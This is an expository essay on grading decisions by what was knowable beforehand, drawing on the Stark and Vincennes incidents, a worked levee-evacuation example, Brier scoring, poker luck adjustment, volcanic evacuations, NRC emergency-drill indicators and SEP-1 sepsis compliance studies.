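Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, 14 months apart, show why the file has to separate beliefs from available facts. Both happened during the Iran-Iraq War, when American warships were patrolling waters where the two countries flew aircraft and attacked merchant ships.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 of the crew. Stark had fired no weapon and launched no decoy. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser's crew had mistaken for an Iranian F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board the airliner died.

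Judging by results alone, Stark should have fired and Vincennes should not have. A captain facing an unidentified aircraft can't use that advice. The Navy's investigations, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp for Stark and Rear Admiral William Fogarty for Vincennes, contain enough detail to judge each decision by what the captain knew at the time.

| | Stark, which held fire | Vincennes, which fired |
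|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | An Iraqi jet would pass by, as others had | An Iranian fighter was descending towards the ship |
| What the instruments showed | The jet turned towards the ship, and its radar locked on | The aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code |
| What the crew should have checked | The jet's course, and whether the ship was ready to defend itself | The altitude over several readings, and the identification code a second time |

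The crew of the Stark had good reason at first to believe that the jet would not attack them. Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and they had not attacked an American warship. A radar plane had told the crew early on that this jet was Iraqi. Given that record, shooting it down at long range would have been hard to defend. But the crew were slow to notice when it turned towards them, had left a weapons-control station unstaffed, and sent their first radio warning only about a minute before the missiles struck. A blinded grader could accept the decision to hold fire and still mark the crew down heavily, because a warning, a full watch and a turn to bring the weapons to bear would have taken little effort and done little harm on any night, including all the nights when the jet flew past.

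On Vincennes, crew members reported a military identification code and a falling altitude, but the ship's recordings showed a civilian code and a steady climb. Investigators thought the operator had probably left the identification equipment aimed at the airport, which military aircraft also used, and had picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Someone suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had already concluded that it was no threat.

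If the captain's beliefs had been true, firing would have been much easier to justify. His grade therefore depends on how much he was entitled to rely on what his crew told him. The crew members who misread the displays need separate grades.

The Navy reprimanded Stark's captain and took no disciplinary action against the captain of Vincennes. The difference may be fair, since the captain of Vincennes received false reports in the middle of a fight. But the investigators in both cases knew the result, so we can't tell how they would have graded the same conduct if the jet had flown past Stark or if Vincennes had hit a fighter.

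### When ignorance excuses

A decider can be excused for not knowing a fact if they could not have found it, or if looking for it would have taken more time or effort than it was worth at the time. We can estimate what a check was worth by multiplying the chance that it would change the decision by the harm the change would avoid.

In the levee example, with the same costs as before, suppose the official puts the chance of failure at 3%. Staying has an expected cost of 0.03 × 500 = 15 units, and evacuating costs 20 + 0.03 × 50 = 21.5, so the official lets people stay. The official could first call the engineer. Suppose one call in twenty reveals a crack, which raises the chance of failure to 41%, and the other nineteen lower it to 1%, which averages out to 3%. With a crack, staying would cost 205 units and evacuating 40.5, so the call would save 164.5 units. A one-in-twenty chance of saving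 164.5 units makes the call worth about 8 units.

The loss from a five-minute call is far smaller than that, so an official who doesn't call has decided badly, even though the engineer would have had nothing to report nineteen times in twenty. If the engineer were two hours away and waiting would mean a loss of 10 units because the roads were flooding, the official would do better to go ahead without asking, and a hidden crack would not count against the official.

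The one-in-twenty figure has to describe what someone could have expected before the flood. Once a crack has caused a levee to fail, it seems certain that a call to the engineer would have found it, and almost any missed check looks inexcusable. Graders should therefore learn the result only after they have decided which checks they expected.

On Vincennes, the people whose job was to report the altitude could easily have compared readings a few seconds apart, and doing so could have changed the decision, so ignorance does not excuse them. Stress may explain their error and reduce the blame, but it doesn't make the reports any better. The display's designers share the fault, because it gave altitude as a number and did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or falling. The captain has a better excuse because he could not check every console himself, but that excuse is weaker to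 the extent that he caused the shortage of time. The earlier decision to pursue the Iranian boats into Iranian waters should have its own file and its own grade.

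## Scoring the choice against the odds

Graders given a file with the evidence but not the result still need a standard for scoring the choice. The most direct standard is expected value. Graders calculate the expected loss from each option and measure how much worse the chosen option was than the best one. The probabilities and losses they use in the calculation are their reference model.

In the levee example, let p be the chance that the levee fails. Evacuating has an expected cost of 20 + 50p, and staying has an expected cost of 500p. The two are equal when

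20 + 50p = 500p, so p = 20 ÷ 450, or about 4.4%

The official should evacuate people if the probability of a flood is above this action threshold and let them stay if it is below. The 20 is the cost of acting, and the 450 is the harm that acting prevents in a flood. Palmer and Richardson apply the same rule to weather forecasts in *Decisions, decisions…!*, where a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from a storm is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

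The score is the expected loss from not taking the best option available beforehand.

| Chance of failure | Expected cost of evacuating | Expected cost of staying | Score for the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 | 10 | Evacuating loses 11 |
| 4% | 22 | 20 | Evacuating loses 2 |
| 5% | 22.5 | 25 | Staying loses 2.5 |
| 10% | 25 | 50 | Staying loses 25 |

The better choice always scores zero, whether or not the river floods. A pass-or-fail grade would treat staying at 5% and staying at 10% as the same mistake, though staying at 10% is ten times as bad. The same arithmetic can grade the threshold in a manual. Following a 5% threshold adds at most 2.5 units of expected loss, while following a 15% threshold can add up to 47.5.

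Graders should compare a choice with the best option available beforehand, because nobody has perfect foresight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) measures "regret" against a decider who always knows what will happen. Evacuating at a 10% risk then has an average regret of 18 units, because it wastes 20 units on the nine nights in ten when evacuation wasn't needed. Staying has an average regret of 43. The gap is still 25, so the measure ranks the two choices correctly, but it also assigns 18 units of regret to an official who decided correctly.

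### The costs behind the threshold

Few officials have a calculated threshold. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, observed that a few individuals usually decide on volcanic evacuations subjectively, with little numerical help. They proposed combining eruption probabilities with a cost-benefit rule.

*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates such thresholds for Auckland, a city built on a volcanic field. For a one-month evacuation, with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, evacuation is worth its cost once the probability of volcanic impact reaches about 0.28%. For a three-month evacuation, with a life valued at NZ$1.8 million, the threshold is about 2.05%. The second threshold is more than seven times the first, even with no disagreement about the volcano. The grader therefore needs costs that someone with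 the authority to set them wrote down before the crisis.

A threshold can also leave out costs that arrive later. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that the best threshold can be higher than the simple ratio if false alarms make people less likely to comply with the next warning. If every unnecessary evacuation cost the town another 5 units in lost trust, the levee threshold would rise from 4.4% to 5.5%. But Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect after Hurricane Bertha, so a grader shouldn't add this cost without evidence that it exists.

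### The six elements of a good decision

Expected value measures the size of a mistake but doesn't explain what led the decider to make it. To explain that, decision analysts often use the six elements in Spetzler, Winter and Meyer's *Decision Quality* (2016). Only some of these elements leave good evidence in a record.

| Element | For the levee official | What a record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate frame | Asking the right question, such as which streets to clear instead of whether to clear the whole town | Little, unless someone wrote down why they posed the question that way |
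| Creative alternatives | Looking beyond "go" and "stay" | The options people discussed, but not the good ones they missed |
| Relevant and reliable information | Getting the latest river reading and the engineer's view | Most of it, from messages with times on them |
| Clear values and tradeoffs | Deciding how much disruption a given reduction in risk is worth | Only what someone wrote down beforehand |
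| Sound reasoning | Making a choice that follows from the odds and the costs | A great deal, because the grader can redo the calculation |
| Commitment to action | Giving the order and sending the buses | The times of the order and the departures |

The biggest problem is values that nobody wrote down before the decision. An official who stayed at a 10% risk can say afterwards that evacuating would have cost 50 units instead of 20. That would raise the expected cost of evacuating to 55, compared with 50 for staying, so staying would no longer count as a mistake.

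Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) asks decision-makers to rate each element of a decision from 0% to 100% before they act. A rating of 100% means that further improvement wouldn't be worth the effort, so reaching it doesn't require endless research.

The lowest of the six ratings sets the overall grade. If an official reasons perfectly from yesterday's river reading, five elements might score 100% and information 10%. The average would be 85%, even though the whole calculation depends on an old number. The weakest-link rule gives a grade of 10% instead, but that grade doesn't measure harm. A poor search for alternatives may have made no difference if evacuation was the best option anyway. Graders can use the six elements to find a weakness and expected loss to see how much it mattered.

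### Scoring the forecast separately

The choice and the probability behind it need separate scores, especially when an engineer supplies the probability and an official makes the choice. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of failure. An engineer who says 90% has made a very bad forecast, but the official still evacuates and scores zero loss. If the engineer correctly says 10% and the official doesn't evacuate, the forecast is good and the choice is bad.

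Graders can score forecasts with a proper scoring rule. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) define it in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, this is a penalty, calculated from the forecast and the event, that forecasters can expect to be lowest when they report what they actually believe. The rule is "strictly" proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. The best-known example is the Brier score:

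penalty = (stated probability − what happened)²

"What happened" is 1 if the levee fails and 0 if it holds. A forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the levee holds and 0.81 if it fails. An engineer who believes the chance of failure is 10% and says so expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Saying 30% would raise this to 0.13, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.10. Without the squaring, the rule would no longer be proper, because the engineer could lower the expected penalty from 0.18 to 0.10 by saying 0% instead of 10%.

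A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but one night's scores can't identify the better forecaster. Suppose the true chance that a levee fails is 10%, and one engineer says 10% while another says 2%. If the levee holds, which happens nine times in ten, the second engineer gets the lower penalty, 0.0004 against 0.01, despite the worse forecast. The better forecaster's penalty is lower by 0.0064 on average, but the nightly difference has a standard deviation of 0.048. Detecting the difference at 5% significance with 80% power would take about 440 such nights.

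Scoring forecasts only after disasters rewards exaggeration. After a levee failure, an engineer who had said 100% gets a perfect score of 0, while one who had honestly said 10% gets 0.81. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 cases and compared an ideal forecast with one that deliberately added a large constant error. Over all the cases, the ideal forecast had an average squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerated one 6.96. When they kept only the highest 5% or so of observations, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

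They cite the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, as an example of the public attention that follows a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a catastrophe has good reason to exaggerate every risk, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also warns. A county can avoid the problem if it scores every forecast, or if it groups nights by what the engineer said instead of what happened.

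The Brier score also counts errors that don't affect the decision. If the levee fails, a forecast of 60% gets four times the penalty of a forecast of 80%, though the official should evacuate in both cases. Flores and colleagues explain that this happens because the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, averages regret over every possible action threshold from 0% to 100%. They derive a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, which for the levee might be 2% to 10%.

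Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Someone who says every night that the levee will hold is right 90% of the time. An engineer who chose an AI adviser by accuracy could easily pick one that never recommends evacuation. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences that were not about healthcare.

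### Subtracting the luck

Poker researchers have a way of keeping the result in the grade while removing much of the luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) developed AIVAT, which estimates how much each chance event helped or hurt a player and corrects the result for it. In simplified form,

adjusted result = actual result + sum of (average estimated value before each chance event − estimated value after it)

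Suppose two players have each put 100 chips into the pot, no more betting is possible, and one card is still to come. One player has an 80% chance of winning, so their expected profit is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 chips.

| Last card | Actual result | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (80%) | +100 | 60 − 100 = −40 | +60 |
| Bad (20%) | −100 | 60 − (−100) = +160 | +60 |

The player gets 60 chips of credit either way. The estimated values don't have to be accurate for the average to be right. If the grader wrongly valued a good card at 80 chips and a bad one at −80, the adjusted results would be 68 and 28. These would still average 60 over many hands, but some of the luck would remain in each result.

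AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices, because good poker players deliberately vary their play. Where cards are hidden, it averages over the hands the player could have held. In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues used it to reduce the standard deviation of the result from about 26 chips per hand to about 8. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a grader could reach the same confidence with about a tenth as many.

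That saving can change a conclusion. Over 10,000 hands against human players, the poker program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the estimate after AIVAT was a gain of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. But even after this adjustment, the luck left in a single hand was about fifty times as large as Pluribus's estimated advantage.

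Most of the information AIVAT needs is unavailable in a one-shot crisis. The grader must know the exact odds of each chance event. Unlike the odds in a card game, the odds of a river flooding aren't known exactly. To remove the luck in a player's choices, the grader must also know how often that player would choose each action in the same position. A county official can't give those frequencies the way an AI program can.

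Wrong odds do far more damage than wrong values. In the poker example, a grader who thought the chance of winning was 50% would adjust both results to 0 instead of 60. More hands wouldn't reveal the error, because each would be adjusted to the same wrong answer. On the levee, a grader who assumes a 10% risk will adjust the cost of staying to 50 units whether the wall holds or breaks. This is the expected cost already in the table, and the grader will get it even if the real risk is 2% and the real expected cost is 10. Adjusting a single flood for luck therefore adds nothing to an expected-value grade.

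The grader must also fix the estimated values before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the Pluribus hands by tuning the values to the data. They could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that every player had won or, with different values, that every player had lost. A grader who waits until after a flood to set the costs of an evacuation has the same freedom, so the reference model must be dated before the result.

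### When nobody agrees on the odds

The main objection to expected-value grading is that in a real crisis there is no agreed probability. In 1976 the volcano La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to explode after a year of increasing earthquakes. Scientists argued in public about whether magma was rising. One report of fresh volcanic glass in the ash suggested that it was, but the report later proved wrong. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and the evacuation lasted four to six months. No large eruption followed, and nobody died. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) ranks the episode among the most costly eruptions of the twentieth century and reports that some people still think the evacuation was unnecessary.

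Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) tried to reconstruct the odds of an eruption in 1976 in their *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano*. They built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links possible states of the volcano to the signs each would produce, and asked experts for the probabilities on each link. They entered the observations available at the time. For 31 August, the network gave a mean probability of 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or blast. The researchers concluded that the evidence could have supported the decision to evacuate, even though the most likely outcome was no eruption.

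This grade is useful, but the method can't remove the risk of hindsight bias. The experts made their estimates decades after a famous crisis, and knowing how it ended may have influenced them. The conclusion can still hold even if their estimates are fairly far off. If the right threshold for Guadeloupe was anywhere near the 0.3% to 2% calculated for Auckland, a 4% probability would have justified evacuation, just as 40% did. This is only a rough check, because the two places differ and the Auckland figures refer to the chance of impact at a particular location. But it shows that experts can disagree enormously about the odds and still agree on the action, as long as all their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

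Suppose credible estimates of the risk at the levee run from 2% to 10%. The 4.4% threshold falls inside that range, so both choices are defensible. Evacuating loses 11 units if the risk is 2%, and staying loses 25 if it is 10%. One fair reply to the objection is to penalise a choice only if it is bad under every credible model, and only by the smallest loss any of those models gives. If the estimates ran from 6% to 10%, staying would lose between 7 and 25 units, so the official's penalty would be 7.

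This rule may be too lenient. Suppose the true risk is 10% on every such night, and the experts keep reporting a range of 2% to 10%. An official who always lets people stay never gets a penalty, but the town loses an average of 25 units each time. The rule also gives officials a reason to look for disagreement. If every expert says 6% or more, one consultant willing to say 4% is enough to cancel the penalty for staying. Someone other than the official therefore has to decide which models are credible, preferably before the river rises.

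A grader could be stricter by weighting the models. With equal weight on 2% and 10%, the average risk is 6% and staying loses 7 units. A grader who wanted to limit the worst possible loss would also prefer evacuation, because its worst loss is 11 units, compared with 25 for staying. But an official could reasonably reject either method, so both are better used to advise officials before the event than to justify punishing them afterward.

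The lenient rule becomes stricter when the grader considers more options. Suppose the official could have let people stay but moved the hospital's patients and put buses on standby. Say this costs 3 units and reduces the harm from a flood from 500 to 300. Its expected cost is 9 units at a 2% risk and 33 at 10%, compared with 10 and 50 for letting people stay without these precautions. Taking no precautions is therefore worse under every credible model, so the official gets a penalty even though nobody knows the odds. The penalty is only 1 unit, because the rule uses the most forgiving model. Still, a grader can often criticise a failure to take small precautions without deciding whether the main decision was right, as with the late radio warning on Stark.

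The official can also lose marks for leaving the range wide. If a call to the engineer would have narrowed the range from 2–10% to 8–10%, the official can't use the wider range as an excuse for not calling.

If lenient grading gives both choices the same reward whenever the odds are in dispute, an AI system in training learns nothing from the cases where advice is hardest to give. It will follow whatever habit it learned elsewhere, such as always recommending caution.

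### When the reference model becomes doctrine

The reference model can become doctrine, because graders have to fix it in advance so that no one can adjust it to fit the result, and decision-makers will then learn to match it. If the county's model gives a risk of 2%, an official who evacuates after a farmer reports water coming through the levee will lose 11 units. In this case the score rewards obedience just as a mark for following the manual would, although it looks more objective.

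In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, an industry preprint about advice to university students, Atkinson (2026) wrote a rule for when a student needed help and trained small AI models to reproduce it. On day 56 of the course, the rule called for no action for 70.1% of the 800 students in the test, while GPT-4o, without special training, recommended action for 73% of them. The trained models followed the rule closely, but the rule used the students' final results, which no adviser could have known on day 56. Atkinson acknowledges that the rule was simple and set by the researcher, and that high agreement with it is not evidence of general skill.

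A county can reduce this risk by recording the official's own odds and the reasons for them, then calculating the loss under both models. The official who heard from the farmer might put the risk at 10%, in which case evacuating loses 11 units under the county's model and nothing under the official's own. The grader must then judge whether the farmer's report justified the higher estimate, and can't use the county's model to do so if it doesn't account for such reports.

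## Scoring compliance with doctrine and checklists

An expected-value grade requires a reconstructed file, several independent graders, and costs and probabilities written down beforehand. Few agencies can do this for every decision, so many check only whether the decision-maker followed doctrine.

In a compliance check, a clerk with the county's flood manual and a log of times can see within minutes whether the official ordered an evacuation when the estimate reached the threshold. The clerk doesn't need to know whether the levee held. The official knows the rule before the river rises and can train to follow it. Every official faces the same rule, so the grade should depend less on who the grader is than in malpractice reviews.

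Doctrine can also draw on far more experience than any one official has. The people who write a flood manual can study hundreds of floods, and if they do it well, an official who follows the manual will usually do better than one who improvises.

Dissatisfaction with expert judgment helped push the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) towards this kind of grade. The NRC introduced its current system for overseeing power plants in 2000. King (2026) writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics had found the previous system inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency.

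### Grading drills at nuclear plants

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for the NRC to judge emergency responses by their results. Its Drill/Exercise Performance indicator instead covers three jobs that plant staff must do in an emergency: classify it by severity, notify state and local authorities, and recommend protective actions, such as evacuating people nearby or telling them to stay indoors.

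Each time staff have to do one of these jobs, the plant records one "opportunity". Real emergencies and the exercises that the NRC evaluates always count. A plant may add other drills if it formally assesses them, but it can't drop an opportunity because staff did badly. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) estimates that a site with one reactor has about 60 opportunities a year: 25 classifications, 25 notifications, 5 protective recommendations and 5 notifications of those recommendations. The score covers the previous eight quarters:

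score = timely and accurate opportunities ÷ all opportunities × 100

"Timely" generally means within 15 minutes. Staff have about that long to classify the emergency once their instruments show that it has reached a given level, and an inspection procedure from NRC (2026) counts the first call to outside authorities as a success only if staff made it within 15 minutes. "Accurate" means that the classification and recommendation match what the plant's approved emergency plan prescribes for that event, and that staff filled in the notification form correctly. When it proposed a change, NEI (2018), the industry's trade association, pointed out that one wrong entry on the form failed the whole notification, even if the error wouldn't have affected the authorities' response.

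A plant that scores at least 90% is "green", and the NRC lets it correct its own mistakes, subject to routine inspection. A plant that scores below 90% is "white" and gets more oversight. A plant that scores below 70% is "yellow", and the NRC gets involved in the corrections.

The 90% threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that inspectors would have reported any significant problem, so they counted silence as success. They estimated 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. They then subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points, which they got by taking the square root of the success rate, and rounded the answer of roughly 87% up to 90%. The square root of a success rate isn't a standard deviation, and NRC acknowledges that the method may not be rigorous. For 120 independent opportunities, or two years'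 worth, the usual formula gives

√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

Failures that cluster in one bad drill would make the real variation larger. Even so, a plant stays green until it fails on 10% of opportunities, nearly three times the 1990s average of 3.6%. That may be a sensible point for a regulator to step in, but a plant can score green and still be worse than the average plant was then.

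Another NRC indicator shows why a regulator might prefer to score compliance instead of counting events. It counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, including those that operators trigger by hand. Some industry representatives warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should, because the shutdown would count against the plant. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the original count, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. The drill indicator gives staff no such reason to hesitate, since they lose nothing by declaring an emergency when the plan calls for it.

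### What a good drill score can hide

Every opportunity has the same weight. If 5 of a site's 60 opportunities in a year are protective recommendations, staff could give the wrong advice about whether people should leave all five times, do everything else correctly, and score 55 ÷ 60, or 92%. The plant would still be green. An inspector would probably notice the errors, but nobody could tell from the score. The NRC first considered separate scores for classifications, notifications and recommendations, but decided there were too few opportunities to support them.

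A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. Suppose staff fail 12 opportunities out of 100, which gives a white score of 88%. If they then succeed at 40 more, the score rises to 91% and the plant is green again, even though the 12 failures still count. NRC staff worried about this at first, then decided it was an advantage because it gives a plant with a falling score a reason to practise. That argument is good if the extra drills are as demanding as a real emergency.

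The NRC recognised that a plant could use the same small team every year and coach it through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counts. It therefore added a companion indicator, which is green only if at least 80% of key emergency staff have taken part in a drill, an exercise or a real event in the past two years. In its guidance, the NRC also tells inspectors not to sample drills that a plant runs for outside auditors, since staff may not behave as they would in a real event.

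Plants score their own drills, and the NRC checks samples. Its inspectors also examine whether the plant's critique identifies and corrects weaknesses, which gives plants some reason to look for their mistakes. However, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the Commission has reduced inspections of drill evaluation from every year to every two years.

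More fundamentally, the score doesn't measure whether the emergency plan is any good. If "accurate" means what the plan prescribes, staff can score 100% by following a plan that sends people into the path of a radioactive cloud. The NRC lists procedure quality among the areas the indicator doesn't cover, along with damage control, worker protection and accident assessment. When the NRC tested the indicator on data from 70 plants, the low scorers were generally plants already known for declining emergency preparedness. This suggests that the score agrees with earlier assessments, but the test didn't measure how well those plants would protect people in a real accident.

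King reports that every indicator outside the green band between 2015 and 2024 involved disturbances in reactor operation. This implies that no plant's drill score fell below 90% in that period. King takes the rarity of poor scores across all indicators as a sign that the industry has improved, and it may have. But when every plant passes, the regulator can't use the pass to tell better plants from worse ones.

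A draft from the industry group NEI, *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), suggests a broader test for a different program. Evaluators would also check whether staff devised their own repairs in time when the procedures didn't work.

### How SEP-1 scores sepsis care

Nuclear regulators have almost no real emergencies against which to test their scores. Each year, by contrast, American hospitals treat more than 1.7 million cases of sepsis, in which a patient's response to an infection damages their own organs. A doctor can't treat the same patient for the same infection twice, but with so many cases, researchers can test whether patients do better when staff comply with a standard.

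The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programs in the US, introduced the standard, SEP-1, in 2015. At first, CMS paid hospitals for reporting their level of compliance, whatever it was. In August 2023, it announced that it would include the level of compliance in a program that adjusts hospitals' payments.

Timing starts when a patient's record lists a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation and a failing organ, all within six hours. The required steps depend on how ill the patient is. Several of them involve lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

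| Patient | What staff must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with severe sepsis | Measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics | 3 hours |
| Low blood pressure, or lactate of at least 4 mmol/L | Give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight | 3 hours |
| First lactate above 2 mmol/L | Measure lactate again | 6 hours |
| Septic shock | Re-examine the patient's circulation and record it; give drugs to raise the blood pressure if it stays low | 6 hours |

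Scoring is all-or-nothing, so a case fails if staff miss one step. A late second lactate test therefore counts as much as late antibiotics. The person checking the record may stop at the first missed step, so the file on a failed case may not show how well staff did on the remaining steps.

This scoring penalises hospitals for treating sicker patients. Suppose a team completes each step 95% of the time, whatever the patient's condition, and that misses are independent. Patients who need only the first three steps get compliant care 0.95³ = 86% of the time. Patients in shock, who are the most likely to die, may need all seven steps and get compliant care only 0.95⁷ = 70% of the time.

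*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 590 patients at four American teaching hospitals. Staff failed to meet the SEP-1 standard for 255 of them. The most common reason was too little fluid within three hours, in 31.0% of the failed cases. Another 19.6% failed because staff didn't repeat the lactate test in time. Only 16.5% failed because antibiotics were late, although previous research, according to Rhee and colleagues, has consistently found prompt antibiotics to be the most important step, especially in shock.

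### Why hard cases fail the checklist

Of the patients who got compliant care, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the others. Compliance may not have caused this difference, because complying is easier with some patients than with others, and those patients may also be more likely to survive.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, half are simple cases and half are complex, and compliance makes no difference to anyone's chance of survival.

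| | Staff completed every step | Staff missed a step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 20 of 400 died (5%) | 5 of 100 died (5%) |
| Complex cases | 50 of 200 died (25%) | 75 of 300 died (25%) |
| All cases | 70 of 600 died (11.7%) | 80 of 400 died (20%) |

Compliant and noncompliant cases have identical death rates within the simple row and within the complex row. In the bottom row, compliance seems to prevent two deaths in five, but only because most compliant cases were simple and most noncompliant ones were complex. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here the difficulty of the case, affects both compliance and survival.

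Rhee and colleagues found this kind of difference between their two groups. In the noncompliant group, 53% of patients reported no fever or chills, compared with 36% in the compliant group. The noncompliant group's patients were also more likely to be confused, to be in shock, to have another acute illness, and to need a bedside procedure such as a breathing tube. An infection takes longer to recognise in a confused patient with no fever and a failing heart, and that patient is also more likely to die, even with excellent care.

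Most earlier researchers relied on billing data and the standard fields of electronic records, which rarely capture such details. Rhee and colleagues had clinicians read the notes, then added patient characteristics to their analysis one group at a time. They report the result as an odds ratio, the odds of death with compliant care divided by the odds with noncompliant care, so a ratio below 1 favors compliance. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how far chance could have moved the estimate.

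| What the comparison allows for | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 (0.37–0.98) |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 (0.42–1.18) |
| Also the source of the infection | 0.71 (0.43–1.20) |
| Also how ill the patient was on arrival | 0.86 (0.50–1.49) |
| Also the complexity of the case | 1.08 (0.61–1.91) |

(The raw death counts give an odds ratio of about 0.71, not 0.60. The gap probably arises because the researchers' models gave each hospital its own baseline.)

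The apparent benefit vanished, but the study doesn't prove that compliance is useless. The last interval includes both a 39% reduction in the odds of death and a 91% increase. Among the 214 patients in shock, the adjustment barely changed the estimate, from 0.52 to 0.53, though the interval still ran from 0.21 to 1.29. Rhee and colleagues therefore think their findings apply mainly to patients without shock. Some of the adjustments could also hide a real benefit. If late treatment makes a patient deteriorate until they need a breathing tube, comparing only patients with equal need for the tube leaves out part of the harm the delay caused.

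Confounding can also lead a grader who looks only at raw figures to conclude that compliance is harmful. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, a review by Ford, Morrison and colleagues published in February 2025, includes a study by Chen and colleagues of 977 patients with low blood pressure. Of the patients who got compliant care, 36% died, compared with 25% of the others, for an odds ratio of 1.61. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.10. The raw difference may have arisen because the sickest patients were easiest to recognise and got the quickest attention.

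During a flood, an official with conflicting gauge readings and a blocked road is more likely to miss the manual's deadline for ordering an evacuation. People are also more likely to die in these conditions, even if the order goes out on time. So finding fewer deaths in counties that met the deadline doesn't show that the deadline saves lives, or that the officials who missed it were careless.

### The case for SEP-1 and the wider evidence

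Ford and colleagues found 17 studies of SEP-1, all observational, so nobody randomly assigned patients to compliant or noncompliant care. Twelve compared patients or hospitals by compliance. Five of those found significantly fewer deaths with greater compliance, at least in some group of patients, and seven did not.

The positive studies differ on which patients benefit. Sloan and colleagues saw a benefit only in patients with shock, but did not adjust for other differences. Choi and colleagues studied 976 patients with shock and found an odds ratio of 0.61. Bauer and colleagues found the reverse pattern in 3,799 patients, with an odds ratio of 0.44 for those without shock and 0.93 for those with it. The 0.93 result could easily be chance. In a small study of 164 patients at one hospital, Utariani and colleagues also found fewer deaths among patients who got every step.

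The defenders' most impressive evidence is a study of 245,740 Medicare patients by Townsend and colleagues. They matched patients who got compliant care with similar patients who didn't, and found that the death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower in the compliant group. A sample this large rules out chance as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out confounding. Rhee and colleagues point out that CMS led the study and that the matching didn't separate patients in shock from those with less severe illness.

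In a study of 6,404 patients at four hospitals, Baghdadi and colleagues found that the death rate was 2.9 percentage points lower with compliant care before they balanced the groups by matching, and 0.1 points lower afterwards. In another large study of Medicare patients, Dierkes and colleagues compared 537 hospitals by their overall compliance and found no association with deaths. Their comparison is closer to the way CMS uses the measure, because CMS pays hospitals for their overall performance.

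The remaining five studies in Ford and colleagues' review compared deaths before and after hospitals began using SEP-1. This avoids some of the confounding, since hard cases arrive in both periods. Only Afshar and colleagues found a significant fall, of 1.2 points at one hospital. But that hospital had started a wider sepsis program at the same time, and they didn't allow for the existing trend in deaths. Barbash and colleagues did allow for earlier trends, in 51,810 patients at 11 hospitals, and estimated a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.1. According to Rhee and colleagues, several such studies suggest that SEP-1 led hospitals to test lactate more often, give more fluid and use more broad-spectrum antibiotics, without reducing deaths.

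Defenders of SEP-1 could fairly reply that these studies test the mandate and not the treatment. Suppose SEP-1 raised compliance by a hypothetical 10 percentage points, and compliant care reduces the death rate by the 5.7 points Townsend and colleagues reported. The death rate among all sepsis patients would then fall by only 0.57 points, well within the range that Barbash and colleagues couldn't rule out. National compliance was still only about 60% in 2023, so the standard may not have had much chance to work.

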